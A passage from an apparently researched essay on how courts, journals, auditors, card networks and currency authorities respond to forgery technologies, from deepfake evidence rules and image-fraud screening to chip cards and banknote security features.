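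This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse of trust, but weaker evidence that norms will work quickly or for everyone. The *New York Evening Graphic* was still passing off composite pictures of scandals as genuine in the 1920s and 1930s, about forty years after half-tone printing arrived. Many of the earlier alterations were cosmetic, so believing them may have done readers little harm. The threat of dismissal can deter a newspaper photographer from faking a picture, but it doesn't apply to someone who fakes a recording for a custody dispute.

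### The case for new court rules

Reformers doubt that jurors will adjust in time. In a 2021 experiment by Nils Köbis and colleagues, people couldn't reliably detect deepfakes but thought they could. Jurors may also find it hard to disregard a convincing fake they have watched, even if they later learn that it is false.

The existing federal rule, Rule 901, makes it easy to admit a video that may be fake. The party offering it needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. The best-known proposal, from Maura Grossman and Paul Grimm, would admit a suspected fake only if the party offering it shows that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect. Normally a judge can exclude evidence on this ground only if the prejudice substantially outweighs the value. Rebecca Delfino would have the judge first decide whether the item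 is more likely than not genuine. John LaMonaca would require corroboration.

Cheng and the reformers disagree mainly about whether judges or jurors are better at spotting a fake. A fake that gets past the judge does limited harm if jurors can learn to be suspicious. Otherwise the judge has to stop it before they see it, although nobody has shown that judges are much better at recognising deepfakes by eye. The advantage of Delfino's proposal is probably that a judge can hear experts and examine the file's history before the jury sees anything.

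The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the US federal rules, has studied AI since 2023. It had rejected a general rule on digital evidence in 2014, on the ground that the existing rules were flexible enough. Its working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), has two steps:

1. The party challenging an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it, wholly or partly. Merely calling it a deepfake isn't enough.
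2. If the challenger does that, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

At the second step, testimony from a witness with knowledge would usually not be enough, because an honest witness can mistake a good deepfake for the real thing. Under the old approach to photographs, by contrast, the witness's word was the whole basis for showing the picture.

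The committee decided in May 2026 that it didn't need the rule yet, because courts had seen few cases. Only 15 of 931 federal judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). But the survey, like the Bank of England's count of returned forgeries, misses fakes that nobody noticed.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the committee's papers, describes a Texas case from one judge's survey response. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and prosecutors obtained an indictment based on events that never happened. They later dropped the case, but the public learned of the fabrication only at the informant's sentencing hearing for obstructing justice. It is unclear whether the informant used AI, and the public record doesn't suggest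 that a forensic examination exposed the recordings.

The committee took up deepfakes again in October 2026. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, told members that she didn't expect any future scientific method to detect AI images, and that no universal check exists because AI companies use separate watermarking systems. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a challenge, such as inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file or a gap in the record of who held the recording. Brinsa points out that at most two of them concern what someone can see or hear in the recording. The draft is therefore shifting judges' attention from the recording's visible and audible features to the file's history.

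It may never take effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, which includes proposed Rule 707 on openly acknowledged AI output, such as a program's comparison of two paintings. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, then rewrote it and held it back after mixed responses.

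The committee plans to keep a finished draft of Rule 901(c) ready in case deepfakes become common. This would shorten the decision lag, but the rule would still have to go through public comment and then to the Supreme Court and Congress, which normally takes more than two years. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Delfino estimated that waiting would leave judges without new tools for at least three to five years.

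The Canadian Judicial Council has issued guidance that applies existing evidence law to deepfakes but doesn't bind judges (Lee, 2026, *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*). Ontario has gone further and drafted civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. The text was due in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

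The decision lag for the US federal courts has lasted about three years so far and has no end date. But if Cheng is right about the old rules, the courts already had an adequate check when deepfakes arrived, and this delay may not count as a lag at all.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Deepfakes can also help people caught on genuine recordings, who can now claim that the recordings are fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". It grows as people learn about deepfakes, because the scepticism that protects jurors from forgeries also makes false denials more believable.

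Courts have mostly refused to accept such denials without evidence. In *State v. Amyda*, which the Iowa Supreme Court decided in October 2026, a woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. Police never found the device that recorded it. The defendant's lawyer pointed to well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had altered this video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court upheld the conviction. The woman had recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the judges found this enough to authenticate the video.

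In 2025, an Ontario court likewise rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage. A federal court in New York overturned a judgment for a defendant whose lawyer had called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured" without basis. But Audrey Mitchell, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a trial in which the judge let defence lawyers question an agent about AI manipulation even though they could offer no support for the theory.

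The ruling in *Amyda* seems right on its facts, but it also shows how much the witness rule has loosened. The woman was asleep, so she couldn't testify that the video matched what she had seen, and instead identified features of the picture. When a witness didn't see the event, vouching for a video can become another feature check. Someone with photographs of her bedroom and of the defendant's hand might be able to put the same features into a fake, and she would identify them just as sincerely.

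### Journals and image-editing software

Biologists often publish photographs as their main results. A paper might show cells under a microscope, or a western blot, in which dark bands indicate how much of a protein a sample contains. Copying one band and pasting it elsewhere can fabricate a result. This took some skill in a darkroom. Photoshop went on sale in 1990, and over the next decade ordinary researchers began preparing their figures on computers.

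Journals had no equivalent of the witness rule. Authors vouched for their figures by putting their names on the paper, but they benefited from its publication, and no opponent cross-examined them. Reviewers saw only the finished figure and generally assumed it came from the experiment described in the text.

In 2002 the *Journal of Cell Biology* began checking every image in the papers it accepted. Its managing editor, Mike Rossner, had found an altered figure while preparing a paper for publication. Staff opened each image in Photoshop and changed the brightness and contrast, which can reveal a pasted edge or an erased background. In the early years about a quarter of accepted papers had at least one figure that broke the journal's rules. Most authors could fix the problem by remaking the figure, but the journal withdrew its acceptance of about 1% of papers.

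Most journals didn't follow for years, and nobody knew how common the problem was across biology until Bik, Casadevall and Fang screened 20,621 papers, published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014, for *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (2016). Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist, searched the figures by eye for repeated images, and her co-authors reviewed the ones she flagged. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers, or nearly 800. At least half of these had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, such as a rotated or altered duplicate. The share of papers with problems had risen markedly over the previous decade.

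The true rate of image fraud was probably higher, because this method misses images that come from a different experiment but appear only once in a paper. The survey also gives some evidence that screening works, since Bik and colleagues found problems in 0.3% of papers in the *Journal of Cell Biology*, against 12.4% in the worst journal. Screening may not explain all of that difference, because a journal known for checking images may also deter people who would fake them.

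Later studies of narrower groups of papers have found much higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies of subarachnoid hemorrhage* (2025) reports image problems in 40% of the studies it covered, all on a type of bleeding around the brain. It also cites rates of 19% in preclinical research on depression and 6.1% in one cell biology journal. The samples are too different to average. Publishers corrected few of the papers on brain bleeding, so old false figures can remain in place for other scientists to use long after a journal starts screening every new submission.

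Checking by eye is slow, so publishers have turned to software that compares a manuscript's images with one another and with those in published papers. In January 2024, the *Science* family of journals announced that it would use such a tool. The American Society for Microbiology adopted one called Imagetwin in 2025, as *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes. The society had published Bik's survey in its journal *mBio* nine years earlier. Counting from 1990, the first journal to check images took twelve years to start, and automated checks took more than thirty years to reach some large publishers.

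Duplicate detection works because someone who fakes a figure in Photoshop usually starts from a real image, so the original may turn up elsewhere. It doesn't address forgeries now made with AI image generators, which can produce a new picture of cells that has no original to match.

General-purpose AI models haven't proved a dependable substitute so far. *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 of them on more than 4,000 questions about faked scientific figures, some from retracted papers but most made for the test. The best model, GPT-5, scored 56% overall. It correctly identified 73% of the images in which one part had been copied to another part of the same image, but only 44% of those that were wholly or partly AI-generated. The models could answer "no forgery", "not sure" or one of three types of forgery, so 44% is well above chance but far too low for a journal to rely on.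 GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better. *THEMIS* also didn't test the commercial tools that journals buy, some of which now include detectors for generated images.

### Why the witness rule aged better

The courts' original rule has lasted because it rests on the assumption that a person who saw the scene, and who faces cross-examination and a perjury charge for lying, will usually not vouch for a false picture. That assumption doesn't depend on photographs being hard to fake, so Photoshop and image generators didn't weaken it. The journals' practice did depend on that, so it began to fail as soon as editing became easy.

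In court, the opposing party also has a strong reason to look for a forgery. A journal reviewer is usually an unpaid scientist with other work to do, and may never learn that a figure was false.

For about a century, the witness rule officially treated good photographs as mere illustrations, and courts had to loosen it before they could use security camera footage. The looser rule depends more on the recording and less on a person, so it is more vulnerable to deepfakes. But even a witness who was present for a conversation can miss a few altered words in a recording of it.

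Journals can't put every author under oath, but they can ask for the original microscope files and the laboratory's records of the experiment. Those can be forged too, but a forger would have to invent a consistent set of files and dates instead of one convincing picture, and the authors' university could check them against its own records.

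## Forged bank statements and cloned payment cards, 1938 to 2022

Auditors check a company's accounts for its investors and lenders. Like journal reviewers, they work largely from material supplied by the people they review, but they can also write to the company's bank, suppliers and customers. In two American frauds more than seventy years apart, forgers answered the letters that auditors had written to outsiders.

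### Drugs that didn't exist

F. Donald Coster, president of the large American drug company McKesson & Robbins, was really a convicted swindler named Philip Musica. Two of his brothers held senior jobs there under false names, and a third helped from outside the company.

At the end of 1937 the company reported $44.3 million of inventory and $25.8 million owed by customers. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) explained in a confidential letter to its members that about $10 million of the inventory and $9 million of the customer debts were fictitious. COMPLIANCEdigital's *Case 1* puts the false items at more than 20% of the company's stated assets.

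The brothers had invented a foreign trade in crude drugs. McKesson supposedly bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, who stored them until a sales agency sold them abroad. A private Canadian bank supposedly collected the money. All seven firms were dummies. The conspirators forged the firms' invoices, shipping notices and monthly bank statements, and McKesson's ordinary clerks entered these in the books alongside real transactions.

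The auditors, Price Waterhouse, spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 accounts. The five suppliers mailed letters confirming the stock directly to the auditors' offices, but the letters were not an independent check because the forgers controlled the suppliers.

The auditors never asked the customers whether they owed the money. The president had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the records showed customers paying promptly and the sales agency guaranteed the debts. The payment records were false, and the guarantee covered only $900,000 and was worthless anyway.

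Many accountants worked this way. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) collected comments from its members that January, and a Georgia accountant asked why auditors spent so long verifying perhaps $3 million of cash and sometimes almost no time on $40 million of stock.

### A new audit rule within a year

The false assets had grown gradually over several years before the fraud came to light in December 1938. About five months later, on 9 May 1939, the Institute's council adopted a report that made two more steps standard practice "wherever practicable and reasonable": auditors should attend when a company counts its stock, and they should write to its customers to confirm large debts. Members approved a revised version on 19 September, and the Institute sent it out on 18 October.

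The profession could move quickly because the checks it needed already existed. Some accountants already watched inventory counts and wrote to debtors when a client agreed. Some companies also arranged checks before the rule came in. Time reported that Schenley, a distiller, hired consulting engineers to confirm for its 1938 annual report that its $44 million of inventory existed.

Accountants also had reason to fear that the government would take over their work. The SEC, the US securities regulator, had ordered an inquiry on 29 December 1938, and an Ohio member warned the Institute that SEC examinations of listed companies would end independent auditing. The profession changed its rule before the SEC published its report on the inquiry (SEC, 1940).

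The Institute defended its old methods. The rule's text, reprinted in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), says they had "with very few exceptions proved sufficient" and attributes the change to public interest and discussion in the press. It also says the new steps would take time to introduce. Most companies closed their books on 31 December, and auditors couldn't attend every stock count on the same day. The ten months from exposure to the final text are therefore mostly decision lag, and the rollout took longer.

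The rule only partly closed the gap that the brothers had used. Auditors could still accept written confirmation from an outside firm that held a client's stock, although they had to make "supplementary inquiries" when the amount was large. Letters to customers would not necessarily have exposed the fraud either, because conspirators who controlled the customers' addresses could have forged those replies too.

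### Twenty years of false bank statements

Peregrine Financial Group, which traded as PFGBest, was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. American futures brokers must keep customers' money in separate accounts. Peregrine's owner, Russell Wasendorf, stole $215 million from those accounts and hid the theft for twenty years, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years in prison in 2013, according to CBS News' *Ex-CEO sentenced to 50 years for stealing $215M*.

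The McKesson fraud took four brothers and seven dummy firms. Wasendorf seems to have forged the documents alone, with Photoshop, Excel, scanners and office printers. InvestmentNews' *Peregrine chief Wasendorf lied to regulators, U.S. charges* (2012) quotes his signed confession. He received the real bank statements directly by post and made counterfeits for his accounting department within a few hours. He later learned to forge online statements as well.

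The National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulator, asked the bank to confirm the balances, but it posted its requests to PO Box 706 in Cedar Falls, the address on forged bank documents. Peregrine's outside auditor made the same mistake, according to an order summary from the federal regulator of futures trading (CFTC, 2013). She let Peregrine's staff prepare the request and the envelope. Wasendorf, who controlled the box, filled in the forms and forged a bank employee's signature. The NFA's president told a Senate committee that banks often use PO boxes for confirmation requests, so the address didn't look odd (Roth, 2012, *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*).

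The NFA did receive the true figure once, in a genuine confirmation from the bank showing $7 million, during its audit in May 2011. *The Wall Street Journal*, quoted in an earlier post from RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* series, reported that a fax arrived a few days later, apparently from the bank, showing more than $200 million. *PFGBest Update* (2013) summarises an outside review by Berkeley Research Group, which found that the NFA's supervisor didn't compare the bank's figure with Peregrine's, and that the junior auditor accepted the corrected copy and assumed the supervisor would deal with it.

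The review also found that 18 of the 23 NFA staff who had audited Peregrine since 1995 had come straight from college. One interviewee called the audits "essentially a paper exercise". Nobody raised an alarm when a firm that had lost more than $12 million since 2000 received $69 million from its owner. RCM Alternatives, a broker's blog, is hostile to the NFA, but the NFA's own account of the review isn't much more flattering. In it, the NFA stresses that its auditors were competent and followed the industry's standard steps, which suggests that the steps themselves were inadequate.

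People disagree about whether anyone warned the NFA. The review found no customer complaints or whistleblowers, but Fox (2012), in *Confirmation.com's Role Uncovering the PFGBest Fraud*, lists a client's 2004 letter about misuse of customers' money and an anonymous 2009 tip asking the NFA to check Peregrine's bank information. Fox founded the company whose service replaced the paper requests, so he had a commercial interest in the story, though he gives specific years. If he is right, the NFA could have recognised the problem up to eight years earlier.

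### An electronic question to the bank

In 2012 the NFA began requiring electronic confirmation through Fox's company, which sends an auditor's question to a bank employee whose identity it has checked. The broker must authorise the request but no longer supplies the bank's address. Wasendorf authorised it on Sunday 8 July and attempted suicide the next day, leaving his confession. Fox writes that Wasendorf had resisted for months, whereas Roth told the Senate that the NFA had sent Wasendorf the form only a week earlier.

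That day the NFA told Peregrine's staff to go to the bank and put its manager on the telephone. The account held about $5 million, but Peregrine had reported roughly $200 million.

On 17 July, eight days after the exposure, the other self-regulators agreed to confirm every futures broker's customer balances electronically, according to CME Group (2012), which runs the largest American futures exchanges. Banks had to report those balances daily from 15 February 2013, according to *National Futures Association "NFA" Sets Implementation Deadline for Phase 1* (National Law Review, 2013). *Enhancing Protections Afforded Customers and Customer Funds Held by Futures Commission Merchants* (CFTC, 2013) describes software that compares each bank's figure with the broker's report and sends an immediate alert if they differ materially.

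Peregrine's recognition lag was therefore close to twenty years, counting from the early 1990s, when the forgeries began and image-editing software had just become available. The decision took about a week and the rollout about seven months.

The response time was short partly because of earlier delay. Bank of America had told auditors after 2008 that it would no longer accept paper confirmations, so the better check was already on the market. That one bank's policy didn't oblige the NFA to use the service for every broker, so RCM Alternatives seems too harsh in concluding that outsiders forced the change on the NFA. Fox traces the NFA's decision to use it for every broker to the October 2011 collapse of another broker, MF Global, which also left customers' money missing. But the NFA might have caught Wasendorf several years sooner if it had applied Bank of America's method to the other banks.

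### Copying a magnetic stripe

Checking a payment card is harder to reform than checking a bank balance, because millions of shops and cardholders have to change their equipment. A card's magnetic stripe stores the account number and a few other details as fixed, unencrypted data, so anyone who can read the stripe can copy it to a blank card. Criminals fitted hidden readers, called skimmers, to cash machines and fuel pumps. They also broke into shops' computers and installed software that copied the data just before the till encrypted it.

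The chip in a payment card contains a secret key that it never transmits. For each purchase, the shop's terminal sends the chip some details, including the amount and an unpredictable number. The chip uses its key to compute a code from them, and the card's issuer, which can derive the same key, repeats the calculation and compares the results. A thief who records the exchange has a code that is good only for that purchase. This makes counterfeiting very difficult. The chip doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card, which is why many countries also require a PIN, and it doesn't protect online purchases where the buyer types in the card number.

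Figliola (2016), in *The EMV Chip Card Transition*, a report for the US Congress, dates the international chip standard to the 1990s. The standard, EMV, is named after the card companies that developed it (Europay, MasterCard and Visa), which issued a version called EMV '96 in 1996. Britain began moving to EMV in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006, according to Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*. Canada began in 2008. In the United States, Visa announced its plan only in August 2011, and MasterCard followed in January 2012.

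The publication of the chip card standard in 1996 is a better starting point for measuring the delay than the date when copying a magnetic stripe became practical, which nobody knows exactly. Britain started switching to chip cards six years later and took about four more years to finish. The United States took fifteen years to announce a plan to switch.

### The liability shift of 2015

American card companies announced that from 1 October 2015 the cost of counterfeit fraud in shops would fall on the card's issuer (usually a bank) or the shop, whichever had not upgraded to chips. Neither the card companies nor the government ordered anyone to upgrade. Before that date, the issuer had generally paid. Afterwards, the shop paid if the customer's card had a chip and the shop's terminal couldn't read it. If both sides had upgraded, or neither had, the issuer still paid. Fuel stations got a later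 deadline, which the card companies postponed twice, finally to April 2021.

The Kansas City Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, found that less than 5% of in-person credit card payments used a chip card at a chip terminal in 2015, compared with nearly 90% in 2022. The share rose similarly for ordinary debit cards but reached only 60% for prepaid cards.

Several problems slowed the early rollout of chip cards in the US. US rules require every debit card to work on at least two unrelated networks, but Visa and MasterCard owned the rights to the chip technology and didn't begin to settle terms with the smaller networks until February 2014. Shops also had to have their new terminals certified before using them. In October 2015, many small and mid-sized shops that had bought terminals were still waiting for certification, but were liable for counterfeit charges anyway. Visa later gave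 them some relief, for example by no longer passing on counterfeit charges under $25.

Hayashi and colleagues used data from card payment processors to compare the year from October 2015 with a year before the shift. They found that merchants' rate of losses from in-person fraud on signature-based cards rose sixfold. After the shift, merchants lost more than 9 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value of stripe payments, but only about 0.02 basis points on chip payments. This gap shows how strong a reason merchants had to upgrade. It doesn't measure how well chips prevent fraud, because issuers usually pay for fraud on chip payments.

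### What happened to fraud

The effect on fraud was much weaker than the adoption figures suggest. The Kansas City Fed has comparable fraud rates only for debit cards, and it divides the card networks into two groups. Visa, Mastercard and similar networks traditionally required a signature, but dropped that requirement in 2018. Networks that grew out of cash machines mostly use PINs. The table shows fraud in basis points of the value of in-person payments.

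| Debit card fraud | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit, signature networks | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Counterfeit, PIN networks | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen, signature networks | 1.6 | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen, PIN networks | 1.1 | 1.6 |

The counterfeiting rate on the signature networks fell to 6.6 basis points in 2017 and then returned to its old level, even as chips spread. In Australia and France, the rate in 2021 was about 0.1 basis points. The signature-network figures depend on an assumption about how much of the large banks' debit business took place in person, but the gap with Australia and France is too large for that assumption to explain.

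The magnetic stripe probably explains part of it. American cards still carried one, and a terminal that can't read a chip may fall back on the stripe. Criminals made cards from skimmed data and deliberately damaged the chips so that terminals would read the stripe instead. If all of a network's counterfeit fraud fell on the one-tenth of payments that still use the stripe, an average of 9 basis points across all payments would mean about 90 on those. This continued use of the older technology, a legacy tail, can cancel most of the benefit of a good check.

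The rollout was uneven, and the new liability rule didn't apply to fuel stations at first. Even so, banks passed more fraud losses back to them in the first year after the rule took effect elsewhere. Hayashi and colleagues think criminals were working harder to exploit the magnetic stripe before it disappeared.

Some fraud also moved to remote purchases, which chips don't protect. Fraud rates on remote payments rose in the United States around the time of the shift, as they had in many other countries that adopted chips. Nobody knows how much fraud moved. The Federal Reserve estimated separate national rates for in-person and remote card fraud in 2012, 2015 and 2016, and the Kansas City Fed notes that nobody has done so since. Even estimates for every year wouldn't show how much fraud moved because of chips, since remote fraud could have grown for other reasons, such as thefts of card numbers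 from online shops.

### Who pays when a cash machine is wrong

The liability shift followed an idea that the security researcher Ross Anderson had helped popularize. His *Why Information Security is Hard* compares how countries treated customers who disputed a cash machine withdrawal. In the United States the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible.

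Banks in the three European countries grew careless, and only epidemics of fraud made them take security seriously. American banks used similar machines but suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Anderson's general rule is to expect trouble when the party who could protect a system isn't the one who suffers when it fails.

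Liability alone does not explain when banks adopted chips. Britain had nearly finished five years before Visa announced its American plan. Based on liability, American banks should have moved first, because they generally paid for counterfeit fraud in shops and could have avoided much of it with chips, while British banks had a history of blaming customers.

Anderson's rule works better if it accounts for who owns the equipment. A bank can usually improve both its cards and its cash machines. In a shop, the bank issues the card but the merchant buys the terminal. Before 2015, an American merchant who bought chip terminals mostly saved the banks money, and a bank that issued chip cards gained little until merchants could read them. Banks had a reason to want chips because they paid for the fraud, but they had no way to get chip terminals into shops.

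Cost probably mattered too. Figliola puts the cost of the American transition at $6 billion or more, compared with $5.33 billion in credit card fraud losses in 2012. Chips would prevent only part of the fraud, and total losses were under 1% of spending. The US government also didn't push or order banks to switch, as many other governments did.

The 2015 rule dealt with the split between banks and merchants by making each pay for its own delay. Merchants' losses surged and terminals spread afterwards, which is good evidence that the incentive worked, although banks were also issuing chip cards at the time and large data breaches had alarmed retailers. But the card companies wrote the rule themselves and could have done so years earlier. Liability therefore explains why American shops bought terminals after 2015 much better than it explains why the card companies waited until 2011 to ask them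 to.

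## Colour copiers, home printers and the dollar, 1983 to 2026

The officials in charge of the dollar started worrying about colour copiers before most forgers could afford one, whereas the American card companies acted long after criminals had learned to copy magnetic stripes. In 1983 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing, which prints the notes, began commissioning studies of the threat. Even in 1985 only two companies sold colour copiers, and the machines cost more than $40,000 each, according to the National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993).

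### The advice of 1985

The Council, which advises the US government on science, wrote two of the early studies. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations from Previous National Materials Advisory Board Reports* reprints their main points. In 1985 the Council expected good colour copiers and scanners to spread within five years. It urged the government to start changing the currency "at once", so that defences would be in place by the end of the decade. It repeated this advice in 1987.

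The greatest concern was a new kind of forger, the office worker who ran off a few notes after hours and would leave almost no trail. Professional forgers printed large batches to recover their costs, which usually gave the Secret Service enough leads to find them.

The Council recommended a security thread, a watermark and a fine dot pattern that copiers would reproduce badly. It wanted several features based on different technologies, because a single advance in copying was unlikely to defeat them all. It also asked the Treasury not to rule out a marked change in the look of the notes.

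The Treasury did rule that out, at least at first. The Series 1990 notes, which reached the public from 1991, looked almost the same as the old ones but had a security thread and microprinting (tiny lettering around the portrait). They had no watermark, although the Council had ranked watermarks among the most effective features. In early 1990, when these changes were still a plan, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Treasury Seeks Means to Make Counterfeit Cash Easier to Detect* reported that experts thought the changes would deter only casual counterfeiters. Canada already had a $20 note with a patch that turned from gold to green, and Britain had a metallic thread that surfaced along the face of its £20 note.

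By then, casual counterfeiters had appeared. Two teenagers in Wichita, Kansas, used a father's colour copier to make $15,000 in $20 notes and went shopping with them. Police caught the pair after they tried to spend a note at a garage sale.

The Council published its third report in 1993. The first thoroughly redesigned note, a $100, came out in 1996, eleven years after the Council said "at once". It had a watermark, colour-shifting ink and a larger, off-centre portrait.

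### What a copier misses

A copier shines light on a note, records what the surface reflects, and prints the result as dots on ordinary paper. The new features exploit what this process leaves out:

- The security thread is a plastic strip inside the paper. It shows up only when light comes through from behind, so a copier doesn't record it. The thread also carries the note's value, which exposes a $1 note that someone has bleached and reprinted as a $20.
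- A watermark comes from differences in the thickness of the paper, and also needs light from behind. A forger can print a pale grey face in the same place, but it will be visible when the note is lying on a counter.
- Microprinting was too fine for the copiers of 1990, which turned the letters into a blurred line.
- Colour-shifting ink changes colour as the note tilts. A copier captures one view of it and prints that in ordinary ink.

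Microprinting was the feature most vulnerable to better scanners and printers. By 2007 a scanner costing a few hundred dollars or less could capture most printed detail. The National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007) predicted that casual forgers would eventually be able to reproduce anything visible in reflected light. Higher resolution doesn't help forgers reproduce a security thread or a watermark, because both are inside the paper.

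But these features work only if somebody checks them. Microprinting is too small to read with the naked eye, and few cashiers hold a $20 note up to the light. American notes were also the same size and colour, so most people told them apart by the numerals in the corners, which were among the easiest parts to copy. Critics of the Bank of England had complained in 1819 about features that nobody would notice in a hurry.

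### The doubling that officials feared

The Secret Service estimated that forgers used office copiers to make $1 million in counterfeit notes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6–8 million in 1992. Ink-jet counterfeiting then grew even faster. The agency had seen only a few ink-jet notes before October 1992, but over the next nine months it recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, averaging about eleven notes each. More than half of the cases involved $20 notes.

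If output had kept doubling every year from $7 million in 1992, it would have reached about $3.6 billion in 2001. Nobody forecast that the doubling would last so long, but the calculation shows why officials were alarmed. The Secret Service recorded $47.5 million of counterfeits of all kinds put into circulation in fiscal 2001, 39% of them made with computers, or about $18.5 million, according to CU Times, a trade paper for credit unions. The early figures include notes that police seized before anyone spent them, and the later ones may leave out notes made directly on a copier, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap.

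The worry about doubling had some basis. Computers produced only 0.5% of counterfeits in 1995, and their share slightly more than doubled each year, on average, over the next six years. The Council had also correctly predicted in the 1980s that printers would become a bigger threat than copiers, because they were cheaper and came with home computers. But the total value of counterfeits did not grow nearly as fast. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) puts the counterfeits passed in the United States at $39.7 million in fiscal 2000 and $102 million in fiscal 2023. The value of genuine dollars in circulation more than quadrupled between 2001 and 2023.

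Part of the reason may be that home printers made it easy to produce poor counterfeits, but not good ones. Nearly 90% of counterfeit notes of $20 or less are now poor copies, typically made on ink-jet printers or copiers, that a cashier could spot with little training. Someone who prints a dozen at home can pass them in a busy shop, but has no easy way to pass thousands.

### Machines that refuse to copy money

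The 1993 report mentioned that defences could also be built into copying equipment. Central banks later worked on this together through the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group and persuaded manufacturers to cooperate.

Many colour copiers now check each page for a pattern of five small circles that issuers print in the background of their notes. If the copier finds the pattern, it blocks or spoils the copy. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified the circles in 2002 while experimenting with euro notes. On the $20 note of 2003, the circles are the zeros in small, scattered yellow 20s. In 2003, Adobe added a separate detector to Photoshop, which the central banks had supplied. Anyone who tried to open a good scan of a protected note got a warning instead of the picture.

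Unlike a watermark, blocking works even if no shopkeeper looks at the note. It is aimed at the casual forger, who uses whatever machine is in the office and gives up if the copy fails. A determined forger can find an old copier or an editing program without the detector. The central banks publish little about the system's results, so it is hard to say how much forgery it has prevented.

### How many counterfeits circulate now

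Judson, an economist at the Federal Reserve, estimates that about $15 million in counterfeit notes is circulating in the United States at any time, and at most $30 million. That is about one note in 80,000, or at most one in 40,000.

Judson's estimate starts from two counts. The first is the Federal Reserve's count of counterfeits among the notes that banks send it, which implies that up to $9.6 million in fakes is in circulation at any one time. This is probably too low, because banks have already removed most fakes. The second is the Secret Service's count of $102 million, which covers a whole year. If a fake typically circulates for one month before someone catches it, that annual figure means about $8.5 million is in circulation at once. If it circulates for three months, the amount is about $25 million. Investigators think that a month or so is typical.

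The Treasury's previous estimate, from 2005 data, was one note in 10,000. Some of the improvement since then reflects Judson's greater confidence that fakes circulate only briefly, rather than a fall in counterfeiting. But the Federal Reserve's own count of suspected counterfeits also fell, from 56.7 per million $100 notes in 1996 to 21.1 in 2004 and 7.6 in 2023. The sharpest falls came while redesigned notes were replacing old ones, which is decent evidence that the new features worked. Judson also credits public education, and her figures can't separate the effects of the new features or education from the effect of blocking copiers from reproducing banknotes.

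Losses from counterfeit notes in fiscal 2023 came to about 30 cents per US resident. Card fraud cost an estimated $12 billion in 2021, more than a hundred times as much.

### The $10 note due in 2026

The Treasury has redesigned the dollar twice since the Series 1990 notes and is working on a third redesign. The Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Bureau of Engraving and Printing's Implementation of Security Features* (2020) gives the dates of the first two. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* gives the planned dates for the third and describes the schedule as in development since 2011.

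| Note | First redesign | Second redesign | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1996 | 2013 | 2034 |
| $50 | 1997 | 2004 | 2028 |
| $20 | 1998 | 2003 | 2030 |
| $10 | 2000 | 2006 | 2026 |
| $5 | 2000 | 2008 | 2032 |

The new $10 doesn't seem to have come out yet. The Treasury Department's *Defendant's Status Report* (2026), filed in March in a lawsuit over access for blind people, describes the note as on schedule for production in 2026. But the Federal Reserve wrote in its print order for 2024 that production would have to start in 2025 for the note to be issued in 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) didn't mention a new design when it ordered at least 173 million $10 notes for 2027.

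Greysheet's *September 2026 Greensheet Market Analysis* (2026), a guide for collectors, reported that officials had still not said what the note would look like. The Bureau normally shows a design six to eight months before issue so that cashiers have time to learn it. There was no sign of an unveiling by early December 2026, so the public probably won't get the note before the middle of 2027.

A delay would not be unusual. The Treasury once expected the redesigned $10 in 2020. The second redesign of the $100, due in March 2008, arrived five years late because of problems with a security feature and with printing the complex design.

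### Polymer notes in Australia

Australia had no such warning. In 1966 it introduced notes with raised printing and a metallic thread, which officials believed would be very hard to forge. Within a year, one gang was passing large numbers of fake $10 notes. Police estimated the total at $1 million, or several thousand fakes per million genuine notes, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia.

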